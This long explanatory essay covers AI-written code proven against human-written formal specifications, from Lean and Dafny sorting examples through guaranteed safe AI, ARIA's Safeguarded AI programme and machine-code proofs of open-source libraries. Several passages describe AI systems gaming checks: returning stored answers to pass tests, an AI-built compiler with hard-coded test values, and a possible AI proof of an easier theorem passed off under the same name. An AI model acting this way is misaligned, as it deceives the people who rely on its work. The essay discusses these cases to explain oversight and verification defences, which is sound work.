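# Human-written specifications for AI-written code and proofs

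## What do the human, the AI and the proof checker each do?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise written specification. Computer scientists have done this for decades, mostly for small, critical programs such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic software. Specialists had to write the proofs by hand, which was slow. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, puts the proof for one kernel, seL4, at 20 person-years. Large language models now write proofs as well as code, which allows a different division of labour. A person writes a formal specification of what a program must do, and an AI system writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. A proof checker, a small program with no AI in it, then checks the proof. If the proof passes, people can run the code without having read it.

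This approach is attractive because AI systems produce so much code. AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, according to Ammann's (2026) programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and the ability to check that software has not kept up. Many developers now accept AI-written code with little or no review, a style of work that Lahiri (2026) describes in *Intent Formalization*.

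### A specification for sorting

A *specification* states, in a formal language, what a program must do or must never do. A formal language has a fixed grammar and meaning, as programming languages do, so a machine can process its sentences. An *implementation* is the code that should satisfy the specification.

Take a function that sorts a list of numbers. In words, the specification has two clauses. The output must be in order, smallest number first, and it must be a rearrangement of the input, with the same numbers in it and each of them as many times as before. Lean, a language in which people write both programs and mathematical proofs, can express this in three lines:

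```lean
def SortsCorrectly (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs : List Nat,
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (f xs) ∧ List.Perm (f xs) xs
```

`SortsCorrectly` is a property that a function `f` may or may not have. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∧ means "and". The order clause, `List.Pairwise`, requires each number in the output `f xs` to be no larger than any number after it. The rearrangement clause, `List.Perm`, requires the output to be a permutation of the input `xs`. Sullivan teaches the same two conditions in *Week 9*, a chapter of a programming course, and stresses that a correct sort needs both, since a function that always returns the empty list would satisfy the order clause but not the rearrangement clause. Together the two clauses fully determine the output, because a list of numbers has only one rearrangement that is in order, but they leave the method of computing it to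 the implementation.

Both clauses are *postconditions*, which are requirements on the results. A *precondition* is an assumption about the inputs, and if a caller violates it, the specification guarantees nothing. The sorting function needs no precondition because it has to work on every list. Binary search, a fast way to look up an entry by repeatedly halving a list, needs the precondition that the list is already sorted.

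Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, marks preconditions with the word `requires` and postconditions with `ensures`. The sorting specification looks like this in Dafny, for a method that rearranges an array in place:

```dafny
method Sort(a: array<int>)
  modifies a
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
  ensures multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))
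```

The line `modifies a` lets the method change the array. The order clause comes next, and the last line is the rearrangement clause. In that clause, a multiset is a collection in which repetitions matter but order doesn't, and `old` refers to the array as it was before the method ran.

Given the Lean specification, an AI system might return this implementation, which programmers know as insertion sort:

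```lean
def insertInto (x : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => [x]
  | y :: ys => if x ≤ y then x :: y :: ys else y :: insertInto x ys

def insertionSort : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => []
  | x :: xs => insertInto x (insertionSort xs)
```

The function `insertionSort` sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and then calls `insertInto` to put the first number where it belongs. For the list 3, 1, 2, it sorts 1, 2 and then places the 3 at the end. Ordinary functional specifications do not cover running time, memory use or information leaks, so a version that took a year to sort a thousand numbers would still satisfy this specification.

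### What the proof must show

A *machine-checked proof* is a proof that an implementation meets its specification, written so that a program can check every step. In the example, it has to establish `SortsCorrectly insertionSort`, a claim about every possible list. There are infinitely many lists, so the proof uses induction. It shows that the function sorts the empty list correctly, and that if the function sorts some list correctly, it also correctly sorts that list with one more number in front. Every list can be built from the empty one by adding numbers to the front, so these two steps cover them all.

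The main work is proving two facts about `insertInto`. The rearrangement fact is that inserting x into a list gives the same numbers as the list with x added. The order fact is that inserting x into an ordered list gives an ordered list. The proof of the order fact compares x with y, the first number in the ordered list. If x is no larger than y, the code puts x in front, and x is no larger than anything behind it because y was already the smallest. If x is larger than y, the code keeps y in front and inserts x somewhere in the rest, so the proof has to show that y is no larger than anything behind it. By the rearrangement fact, the numbers behind y are x and those that were there before, and y is no larger than any of them. Sullivan's Lean proof follows this argument and takes several dozen lines for six lines of code.

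A *proof checker* is the small trusted program that accepts or rejects a proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. Lean's checker is called the kernel. It takes the statement and the finished proof, and confirms that each step correctly applies a rule of logic and that the whole proof establishes exactly that statement. These checks don't require any knowledge of sorting. Suppose the AI system had written `y ≤ x` in the code instead of `x ≤ y`. Inserting 3 into the list containing only 1 would then give 3, 1. The order fact would be false, so no sequence of valid steps could prove it, and a sound kernel would reject any attempted proof from the AI system.

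Dafny instead turns the code and the specification into one large mathematical formula and passes it to an automatic solver, as Dafny (2023) explains in a tutorial on sorting. Where the solver cannot finish the proof alone, the programmer or an AI system supplies hints. Most of these are loop invariants, statements that are true when a loop begins and after each pass through it. This approach saves a great deal of proof-writing, but it requires trusting the translation and the solver, which together are much larger than a kernel.

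### Why nobody has to trust the AI system

Finding a proof is hard. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, points out that most of the interesting questions about programs that handle data of unlimited size are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer them in every case. Checking a finished proof requires no search, so even a very large collection can be checked quickly. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, held over 200,000 theorems from 750 contributors in February 2026, according to *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* by Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026). On the Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark of proof checkers, the official kernel now checks Mathlib in about 34 minutes of processor time, and the fastest independent checker takes about one minute.

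An AI system can therefore be unreliable and still useful. Donaldson describes language models as tireless, fallible generators of candidate proofs. When a model invents an invalid step, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again, so the mistake wastes time and computing power. Kleppmann concludes that programmers could stop looking at AI-written code, much as they do not look at the machine code a compiler produces.

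The same reasoning applies to an AI system that is trying to deceive. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For these it recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem statement in a "challenge" file, on a machine that the AI system cannot access. Comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, checks it with the kernel, and confirms that the proved theorem matches the one in the challenge file. Without that comparison, an AI system could prove something easier and present it under the same name. A newer version of the manual lists "unaligned AI" among the high-risk situations that call for this procedure.

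This makes the arrangement a form of oversight as well as a way of producing better software. AI safety researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work is too extensive or too difficult to inspect directly. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement but a proof that fills hundreds of pages and that few people can follow. Once somebody has written the proof in Lean, a person has to check only that the formal statement expresses the theorem. For software, the specification is supposed to be the short part that a person checks instead of the long one.

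### How proof compares with testing and code review

Software teams have mostly relied on testing and on reading each other's code. A test runs the program on one input and checks the result. A function that sorts lists of exactly ten whole numbers between 0 and 255 has about 10²⁴ possible inputs, so a test suite can cover only a sample of them, while a proof covers them all. An AI system that aims to pass the tests could write a sorting function that stores the right answers for the tested lists and returns nonsense for all others. De Moura reports that a C compiler built by AI agents at Anthropic similarly contained hard-coded values that satisfied its tests. Code review depends on what a reader notices. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed the private communications of millions of users, went undetected through two years of code review.

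Testing has strengths that proof lacks. Donaldson worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years before turning to fuzzing, or running a program on many random inputs. Fuzzing found real bugs in systems of millions of lines, a scale that formal methods had struggled to reach. A test also exercises the compiled program, the libraries it calls and the machine it runs on together, while a proof usually covers the source code and assumes the rest works correctly.

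The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish. According to Lean's manual, someone who follows the comparator procedure must still trust the soundness of Lean's logic, the kernel that implements it, comparator itself, the sealed-off environment, and the absence of human error in the challenge file. Anyone who runs the software must also trust the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. The specification belongs to the trusted base too, since no proof can establish that it was the right thing to prove.

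A verified program can still have bugs in code that its proofs don't cover. AI agents had written and verified a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library, with a theorem that decompressing compressed data (up to a gigabyte) returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation and set an AI agent to attack the code. After 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the Lean application code. It did find a way to crash the part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. It also found a buffer overflow (a write past the end of reserved memory) in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. The runtime is part of the trusted base, so the proofs didn't cover it either.

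### Verification, validation and the argument for oversight

*Verification* shows that code meets its specification, while *validation* checks whether the specification describes what people want. When specialists call a program correct, they mean only that it meets its specification, as Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) explains, but most people take "correct" to mean that the program has no bugs.

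Lahiri gives the example of someone asking for a function that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the function might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4. It might also drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Each reading has a clear specification, and an AI system could write code for either and prove that the code meets the specification. The proof checker would accept both proofs. Only the person who asked knows which reading is right, and Lahiri regards this as the central obstacle to validating specifications.

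The case for relying on specifications as a means of oversight comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The proof checker is sound: it accepts a proof only if what the proof claims to establish really follows.
2. The specification captures what people want.
3. People can establish (2) with less effort than it would take to read the code.

Therefore people can oversee code that they never read.

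Premise 1 is not guaranteed to hold. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in the kernel within a week. The first, fixed on 22 July, which Lean (2026) credits to Patrick Hulin working with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, did not affect the comparator procedure. The second, fixed on 28 July, did affect it, because it allowed a malicious program to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including false ones, according to the release notes from Lean (2026). The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug but had a different one, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, demonstrated a proof that exploited both. The current official kernel rejects all 97 invalid proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena's test suite, but several of the 36 checkers listed there still accept some of them.

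Even so, premise 1 looks like the safest of the three. De Moura says a suitable kernel is a few thousand lines long, and every user of the language depends on the same kernel, so a repair helps them all. According to Computer Things, bugs in the prover are far rarer than any other way verified code goes wrong. Specifications lack this shared benefit because each program needs its own, and a mistake in one can go unnoticed even when the proof is valid.

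Dafny's sorting tutorial contains such a mistake. It defines what it means for the part of an array between two positions, `left` and `right`, to be in order, but the definition imposes a condition only when `left` is greater than zero. The sorting method applies the definition with `left` equal to zero, so the order clause is true of every array, and a method that did nothing would pass verification. The tutorial says that the proof still succeeds without the loop invariant about order, and presents this as a sign of effective automation. The tutorial's sorting code is fine, but premise 2 fails for its specification, even though people who know the language well wrote the example.

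Opinions differ on premise 3, partly because people compare different things. Kleppmann finds writing a specification vastly easier than writing a proof by hand. Miranda likewise compares checking a formal statement with checking a proof. De Moura compares writing a specification with writing an optimised implementation, and adds that a slow program which is obviously right can serve as the specification for a fast one. Meyer (2025) is much less hopeful in *AI for software engineering*. He argues that developing formal requirements is as hard as developing programs, though in a different way, and that in practice neither comes out right at the first attempt, so people must go back and forth between them. None of these is quite the comparison in premise 3, which is between the effort of confirming that a specification is right and the effort of reading the code. For insertion sort the saving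 is negligible, since the specification is three lines and the code is six. The saving would be large for a sorting routine that ran to thousands of lines because somebody had tuned it for speed on particular hardware, since the same three lines would still specify its output.

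## Who proposes this arrangement, and what must their specifications describe?

Several groups want AI systems to prove things about programs such as sorting routines. Their specifications describe only what happens inside the computer, as the specification for sorting does when it mentions only lists of numbers. Others want proofs that a DNA synthesiser, a power grid or an AI system will not hurt anyone, so their specifications also have to describe machines, people and acceptable levels of risk.

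### Proofs about code alone

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the word *vericoding* for generating code together with a proof that it meets a given formal specification. He contrasts it with "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in plain English and gets code that may have bugs. In his short talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark presents vericoding as an alternative to deploying the most powerful neural networks. Developers would use the networks to discover new algorithms, have them write those algorithms as ordinary software with proofs, and run only the software. Tegmark says that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask for the code and verify it rather than put Bengio on board to steer.

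The plan depends on the conjecture that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge as code. When Tegmark gave the talk, AI systems could write code and prove it correct for 27% to 82% of benchmark tasks, depending on the language. He and his collaborators were also verifying the messaging app Signal.

De Moura wants to rebuild, layer by layer, the software that most other software depends on: cryptography, data structures, compression, databases, parsers and compilers. The specifications would state properties that engineers already care about. In SQLite, the database engine in every smartphone, a crash during a write must never corrupt the data, and readers must never see a half-finished transaction. In an encryption library, no branch or memory access may depend on the secret key, because an attacker could otherwise work out the key from the timing. Whoever writes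 the specification has to know about such attacks in order to rule them out.

Atlas Computing works on the specification step. In the 2024 talk *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis*, Shaowei Lin presented the roadmap that Atlas drew up with the Topos Institute. Lin argued that formal verification offers society the best protection against attacks by people or AI systems, and that AI assistance could make it common enough to favour defenders. Lin, Miyazono and Winham followed this in 2025 with *A Toolchain for AI-Assisted Code Specification, Synthesis and Verification*, where "synthesis" means generating the code. The funder Schmidt Sciences says in *Evan Miyazono* that Atlas is building a tool to generate, review and validate formal specifications.

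Much existing critical software has no specification. HighVoltage, a project of Math, Inc. and the verification company Galois, is meant to show that AI-assisted verification can handle the old C code in critical infrastructure. Galois hopes to cut the work from person-years to person-days, according to *High Voltage*. RAND's Center for AI, Security and Technology conceived and funds the project.

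### Provably safe systems

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) extends the idea from programs to hardware and institutions. It starts from *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Computers would contain hardware that runs only such code. Drones, laboratory machines and chip factories would operate under *provable contracts*, in which secure hardware checks every action against formal rules before the device can carry it out. *Meta-contracts* would govern changes to those rules. One might define a voting procedure, and the highest-level one might encode basic human values.

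Their main illustration is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. Under the proposal, the design system would produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. Neither the synthesis machine nor the drones would start without a proof of safety.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states. So if a safety property has no proof, they conclude, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable hostile AI may find it. The argument's weakness is that the theorem is about the axioms, so a proof rules out every violation that the formal description of the machine allows for, but no others. The description, including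 the specification, is therefore as critical as the proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specifications, with AI help to check that nothing desirable is missing. They leave requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" for later and begin with easier ones. They write that it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but a thief with a stolen password would still meet that requirement. They also mention that for 15 years the code guarding against an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A lock proven to open only for the right code would have met its specification throughout that time, even though the code was easy to guess.

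Tegmark's plan for extracting algorithms from neural networks has a similar gap. Tegmark and Omohundro give translators, image generators and chatbots as examples of machine learning that outperforms anything people know how to code. Turning a translator into readable code would make a proof possible in principle, but someone would still have to state formally what makes a translation good.

### From "this function sorts" to "this system causes no harm"

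*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the most explicit account of what a proof about the world would need. Its co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Bengio. They use the term *guaranteed safe AI* for a family of approaches that each have three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* supplies a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

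In simplified form, the step from sorting to safety looks like this:

```text
Sorting:  for every list x,
          f(x) is in order and is a rearrangement of x

No harm:  for every situation s that the world model M allows,
          the probability in M that the system's action in s
          leads to harm is at most ε
```

The second statement includes three things that the first lacks. One is the model M, which is needed to connect an action to its later effects. Those effects determine whether the action is harmful, whereas a sorting function can be judged by its output alone. Another is a definition of harm. Researchers have proposed formal definitions based on formal accounts of causation, but Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that people will dispute the borderline cases. Ammann suggests measuring a harmful outcome against what would have happened if the system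 had done nothing. The third is the number ε, the acceptable risk, which no proof can supply. A limit of zero would keep every self-driving car off the road, and any other limit is a decision about how much danger some people may impose on others. Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally settle it.

Errors in the model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a system proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000.

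They grade the options for each part by how much safety an option would give if it worked, which is a different matter from how feasible it is. For the safety specification there are eight levels:

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system by intuition and preference |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal specifications of limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
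| 4 | Formal logic at the top level, with neural networks supplying the meaning of some human concepts |
| 5 | Specifications that AI systems assemble from parts, all of which people have audited |
| 6 | Hand-written formal specifications of comprehensive safety properties |
| 7 | A complete formal account of everything people might want, in all contexts |

Specifications for ordinary software mostly belong at level 3. At level 4, a neural network might decide what counts as an injured person, so people could read the logic of the specification but not all of its meaning. At level 5, AI systems draft the specification and people rely on human auditors to notice what is wrong.

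World models range from level 0 to level 5. At level 0, assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Levels 1 to 4 are, in order, black-box simulators, machine-learned causal models, causal models that experts have fully audited, and models proven to be sound abstractions of physical law. At level 5, the specification must hold in every possible world, so no model is necessary. The sorting specification needs no world model because it covers all lists, whatever the world is like.

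Verifiers have eleven levels. The lowest offer no guarantee or rely on various kinds of testing. Next come automated attacks and methods that would cover every input if they ran forever. Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or above for strong guarantees. A level 8 verifier measures how much of the system's state space it has covered in a finite time. A level 9 verifier puts a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and a formal proof can bring that limit down to zero relative to the model. Level 10 also requires that people can read and understand the proof, but Dalrymple and colleagues consider this unnecessary for formal proofs, since a few hundred lines of code can check them.

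Their examples show how quickly the descriptions grow. For an AI system that translates programs from C to Rust, the specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain classes of vulnerability. Even this task needs a small world model, made up of preconditions on the inputs and assumptions about what an attacker can do. For a medical diagnosis system, the specification requires precise diagnoses and effective treatment recommendations, and the world model, which nobody has written, has to describe human physiology, disease and the patient's environment.

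### How ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme changed

The largest test of these ideas is a programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, was the programme's first director. Under its original thesis of early 2024, the programme would demonstrate that advanced AI can do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, which would help build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper". Omohundro explains the mechanism in a comment on Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The AI system can use any computation to find a solution, but it must deliver the solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification, including the safety criteria. The gatekeeper checks the proof and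 blocks the solution if the check fails.

In November 2025 ARIA was about to choose a team to develop machine-learning systems for the programme, but it stopped the selection and put the effort into tools that any AI system could use. Dalrymple said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, and thought the selection would more likely than not end with no winner.

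ARIA also dropped the gatekeeper aim. It had hoped that the most dangerous AI systems might never become openly available, a hypothesis it now calls falsified. In a second thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will work on making society more resilient. She also reports moving to the tooling the £18 million once meant for machine learning. None of these reasons is a finding that specifications about the world had failed, but the changes made software the programme's first target and left energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials for later.

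Ammann writes that as AI systems do more of the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people need to audit these carefully. One strand of the programme therefore concerns how people and AI systems write and review formal documents together. It covers tools that translate between informal intent and formal text, and methods for drawing out requirements that experts know but have never written down, or that are spread over several organisations. It also covers tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The hope is that a small human team could direct and check a much larger fleet of AI agents. Another strand concerns who decides what risk is acceptable. It includes ways for affected groups to deliberate about safety specifications, and mathematical bargaining methods for combining their preferences when they disagree.

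Also in May 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) cybersecurity call offered £20 million for software with machine-checked security proofs. Three to six "blue teams" build the software and one independent "red team" attacks it, in eight-week cycles. The blue teams have six weeks to build and verify a component against a declared specification and threat model. The red team, which can watch the whole process, then has one week to break it, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. ARIA's reasons for attacking software that already has a proof are that the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit real attack paths, and assumptions in the trusted base may fail in use.

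The call also limits what the proofs can cover to "pure cyber" attacks, which consist only of sending bits to a machine. ARIA argues that these attacks work by making code behave in ways its designers did not intend. If people can specify all the permitted behaviour and prove that the code stays within it, attackers have no unintended behaviour to exploit. The proofs would not cover attacks that rely on tricking employees, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks, so preventing all of them would still leave most of that cost.

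### Objections, and what they mean for code

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* singles out two critiques as the most substantial: Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson granted that AI would help find proofs, but he argued that the difficulty lies in the earlier steps of modelling and specification. The rapid progress of AI provers since then therefore does not address his objection.

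**The world is too complicated to model.** Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal tools to check the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but nobody proved that the rover would land. He says that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

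Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. A model that shows only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a proof that nothing overheats. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check only whether any of its proteins can help it through the membrane of a human cell, without modeling the rest of the body. She concedes that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. The test is also narrower than "no harm", because a DNA sequence that codes for a toxin might pass. Omohundro suggests a simpler specification, in which a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and the proof shows that the machine makes nothing else. This is feasible because the board decides which sequences are safe, so the proof doesn't have to establish that.

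Proofs about code have a smaller version of the same problem because they rely on models of the machine. ARIA notes that manufacturers typically specify a processor's behaviour only in prose, over hundreds of pages, with ambiguities that show up when two implementations behave differently. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

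**Physics may change.** Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. This objection hardly affects the specification of a sorting function. For systems that do depend on physics, Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are reliable within known limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. This seems sufficient for the systems they have in mind, and Ammann excludes any AI that could discover and exploit new physics. Dalrymple and colleagues also raise a more practical worry, that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

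**A guarantee based on a model can fail if the model is wrong.** Dickson reads the proponents as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the safety specification can contain probabilities of harm, so the result may be a limit on risk. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's essay, approves of monitoring a system while it runs but says that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. Ammann wants the monitor because the model may be wrong. If observations depart from the model's predictions, a more cautious backup controller takes over. That is sound engineering, but as another commenter observed, it makes "guaranteed" a misleading name. Verified software has the same limitation, and ARIA has a red team because its models may be wrong too.

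**The proof may be about a different machine.** Dickson asks how someone who buys a DNA synthesiser with a valid proof would know that the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof, down to its circuits. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems. A company that receives source code and a proof is better off, because it can check the proof and compile the code itself. Someone who uses a program over the internet has to trust the operator to be running the verified version.

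One objection is that nobody can specify harm. If developers want a chatbot that never gives harmful advice, the specification has to cover everything people might do with the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues consider replacing harm with something measurable, but a measure that tracks harm in normal conditions can stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against the measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also require developers to formalise what they want, and that AI systems can criticise draft specifications and find cases where two drafts differ.

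Ammann also proposes less demanding specifications. A specification can forbid particular states in a particular setting, such as an overloaded power line, without defining harm in general. It can also require only that the system stay in states from which a simple backup controller could restore safety, and a verifier may need to check this just two steps ahead. She concedes that chatbots can't be given a formal safety specification, because natural language is too open a domain.

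Hatfield-Dodds considers that concession damaging. He complains that advocates describe well-understood, closed domains when they argue that guaranteed safe AI is feasible, but current or near-future AI in general when they argue that it is necessary. Ammann's best answer is that the benefits of many narrow applications add up, and that secure infrastructure would limit the damage that hostile people or AI systems could do. This justifies verifying firewalls and power grids, but it does not show that anyone can write a specification for a general-purpose AI system that talks to people. Hatfield-Dodds is more convincing on that point.

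The objection is weaker for code but still applies. A programmer rarely has to define harm, but does have to define "duplicate", "valid credentials" or "unauthorised", and an AI system that searches for any program satisfying the definition may find one that nobody wanted. For some programs, the objection applies in full. De Moura asks who decides what "correct" means for a medical device, a voting system or a program that monitors other AI systems, since their specifications encode values as well as logic. He expects that formal, public specifications will let people audit these choices, and that AI systems will explain them in plain language to people who cannot read the formal text. Those people would then rely on an AI system to understand the specification, the one document they were supposed to check themselves.

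## How much code can AI already prove correct when the specification is given?

In 2025, AI systems still failed most of the Lean programming exercises researchers gave them. By late 2026, they were proving properties of widely used libraries, down to the level of individual machine instructions. For much real software, finding the proof is no longer the main obstacle. However, the largest of these results needed only a very weak specification.

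### Benchmarks that supply the specification

The vericoding benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues (2025) contains 12,504 formal specifications for Dafny, Lean and Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs). At the time, off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

Part of the gap probably comes from how much of the proof the model has to write. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark that uses the same classical algorithms in all three systems, distinguishes a "syntax barrier" from a "search barrier". In Dafny and Verus the model mainly has to write annotations that the solver can use, while in Lean it must find a sequence of commands that completes the proof. The vericoding percentages are also not strictly comparable, because the mix of problems differs between systems.

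An older test, DafnyBench, sets an easier task. The model gets a Dafny program that lacks some of its hints, such as loop invariants, and must restore enough of them for the verifier to accept it, without changing the specification. The best result in the original study was about 68%. When researchers repeated the test for the vericoding study, the best single model reached about 89%, and at least one model succeeded on about 96% of the programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that describes the repeat, cautions that DafnyBench tests only local repairs.

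Larger systems are a harder test because each proof depends on many other parts of the code. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) took 849 proof tasks from eight Rust systems that already had Verus proofs. In these tasks, unlike in new software, the model is given exactly what to prove, and the existing proof guarantees that the task is possible.

Specialists who tried AI systems on their own work saw them improve quickly. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could at the time complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert as its "project manager". A group at Microsoft Research wanted provably correct versions of the algorithms in a standard textbook. It trained models on a dataset of more than a million lines of code and proofs, found them inadequate, and set the work aside. According to *Formalizing Data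 Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026), the group returned to the idea after using AI to build eight libraries with proofs, two of them for concurrent programs.

### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published a study of 123 open-source libraries in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains the motive for the study: AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, so the standard defences are no longer enough and developers need ways to prove that code is bug-free.

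The specifications came from existing fuzz tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs open-source libraries on enormous numbers of generated inputs. To make this possible, developers write short programs, called entry points, that pass an arbitrary sequence of bytes to a library. For a library that reads documents, an entry point might look like this in C:

```c
int test_one_input(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
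    Document *doc = parse(data, size);
    if (doc != NULL) free_document(doc);
    return 0;
}
```

This test ignores the contents of the document that `parse` returns, so it can only detect crashes. Other fuzz tests contain assertions, which are conditions that the program checks as it runs. A test for a compression library might assert that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original.

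To get from such a test to a theorem takes four steps:

1. Compile the entry point and the library into a single program for RISC-V, a family of processors with a comparatively simple set of instructions.
2. Describe the machine in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs similar to Lean. The description covers what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory, and how the Linux operating system responds when the program asks for something.
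3. State the outcome that the fuzz test expects as a property of the compiled program.
4. Have Claude write a proof of that property, and have Rocq's kernel check it.

In simplified form, the change looks like this:

```text
Fuzz test:  for each input the fuzzer has tried,
            the program exited normally

Theorem:    for every input shorter than 64 MB,
            the program, running on the modelled machine, exits normally,
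            with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion
```

Claude proved no-crash theorems for 239 fuzz-test entry points in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

Suppose `parse` contains a loop that reads the input one byte at a time. Proving that the loop never reads memory beyond the input requires a loop invariant, here that the reading position never passes the end of the input. If the programmer forgot to check for the end of the input in some unusual case, the invariant is false in that case, and the failed proof attempt shows where to look for the mistake.

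### Why the proofs concern machine code

A proof about the compiled program removes the compiler from the trusted base, because the proof holds however the instructions were produced. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Malte Leip (2026) of the security firm Zellic writes that a full model of machine code is also simpler than a full model of a programming language, and that it covers programs from many languages and compilers. Developers also don't have to rewrite their old code in a language designed for verification.

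Using RISC-V makes the proofs easier but less directly useful. Leip quotes Anthropic acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The proofs cover RISC-V programs that use musl, a simpler C library. Someone who installs one of the libraries on a laptop therefore runs instructions that the proof does not cover. The theorem is still good evidence about the source code that both versions share, but it does not rule out faults from the laptop's compiler or from glibc.

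Proving properties of programs that use glibc on x86 is much harder than for those that use musl on RISC-V. Even a routine for comparing two pieces of text, which takes 14 instructions and four branches in musl on RISC-V, has 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the version that glibc selected for Leip's processor. Leip's team began work in mid-September 2026 and had nevertheless proved a security property for complete runs of an x86 program with glibc by the end of October. The theorem assumes one particular processor and allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up.

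The theorems about the 123 libraries have assumptions of their own, which work like preconditions:

- **Inputs are shorter than 64 MB.** A counter that overflows only after four billion bytes could still cause a crash.
- **The program has a single thread.** Many programs run several threads at once, and two threads that change the same data at the wrong moment can corrupt it. The proofs do not cover such bugs.
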